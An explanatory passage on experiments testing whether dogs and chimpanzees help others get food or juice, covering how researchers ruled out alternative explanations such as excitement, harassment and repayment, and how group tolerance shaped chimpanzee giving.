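The strongest positive results come from tests that rule out most other explanations. In one such test, Quervel-Chaumette and colleagues taught pet dogs to pull in a tray of food for themselves, then moved the food so that only another dog could eat it. The dogs kept pulling for longer when a familiar dog could eat the food than when that dog was in the room but couldn't reach it, or when the cage was empty. They also gave more food to familiar dogs than to unfamiliar ones.

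A companion that couldn't reach the food had less effect, so the dogs were not just excited by company. Begging made no difference. At the end of each session the dogs pulled again at once when the food was for them, so they had not been too tired or confused. Habit kept them pulling, but it can't explain why they stopped sooner for a stranger. The obvious remaining explanations are that the dogs cared about their companion or expected something from it later.

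Edwin van Leeuwen and his colleagues found something similar in chimpanzees at a sanctuary. A chimpanzee could press a button that made juice flow from a fountain. Others could drink the juice, but the fountain was too far away for the chimpanzee pressing the button. As the study went on, the chimpanzees pressed more often and for longer. When the juice came out of a fountain beyond the fence, where nobody could drink it, they pressed less often and more briefly.

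Juice flowed in both conditions, so the difference can't be explained by chimpanzees liking to see it flow. They must also have noticed whether their presses gave anyone juice. Harassment by thirsty companions might explain some of the pressing, but it is less likely to be the main cause because the group with the least aggression pressed most.

Repayment is much harder to exclude, because chimpanzees that live together have years in which to return a favour. Schmelz's chimpanzees gave up a quarter of their own food to repay a partner that had seemed to take a risk for them. Nicolas Claidière and colleagues found that chimpanzees became more generous after others had been generous to them, even towards animals that had not fed them. But researchers who looked for repayment within the choice tests by Silk, Brosnan and Horner found none. An animal may also return favours without planning to,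 because it feels friendlier towards companions that have fed it, which would make repayment hard to separate from concern for the partner.

Van Leeuwen's study compared three groups of chimpanzees at the same sanctuary, and the more tolerant groups gave more. In the least tolerant group, chimpanzees gave mainly to relatives, while in the others they also gave to unrelated companions. If the groups had differed only in how well they understood the button, tolerance would not have predicted how much they gave. A chimpanzee's readiness to feed others therefore seems to depend partly on its group, so a result from one zoo is a poor guide to the species.
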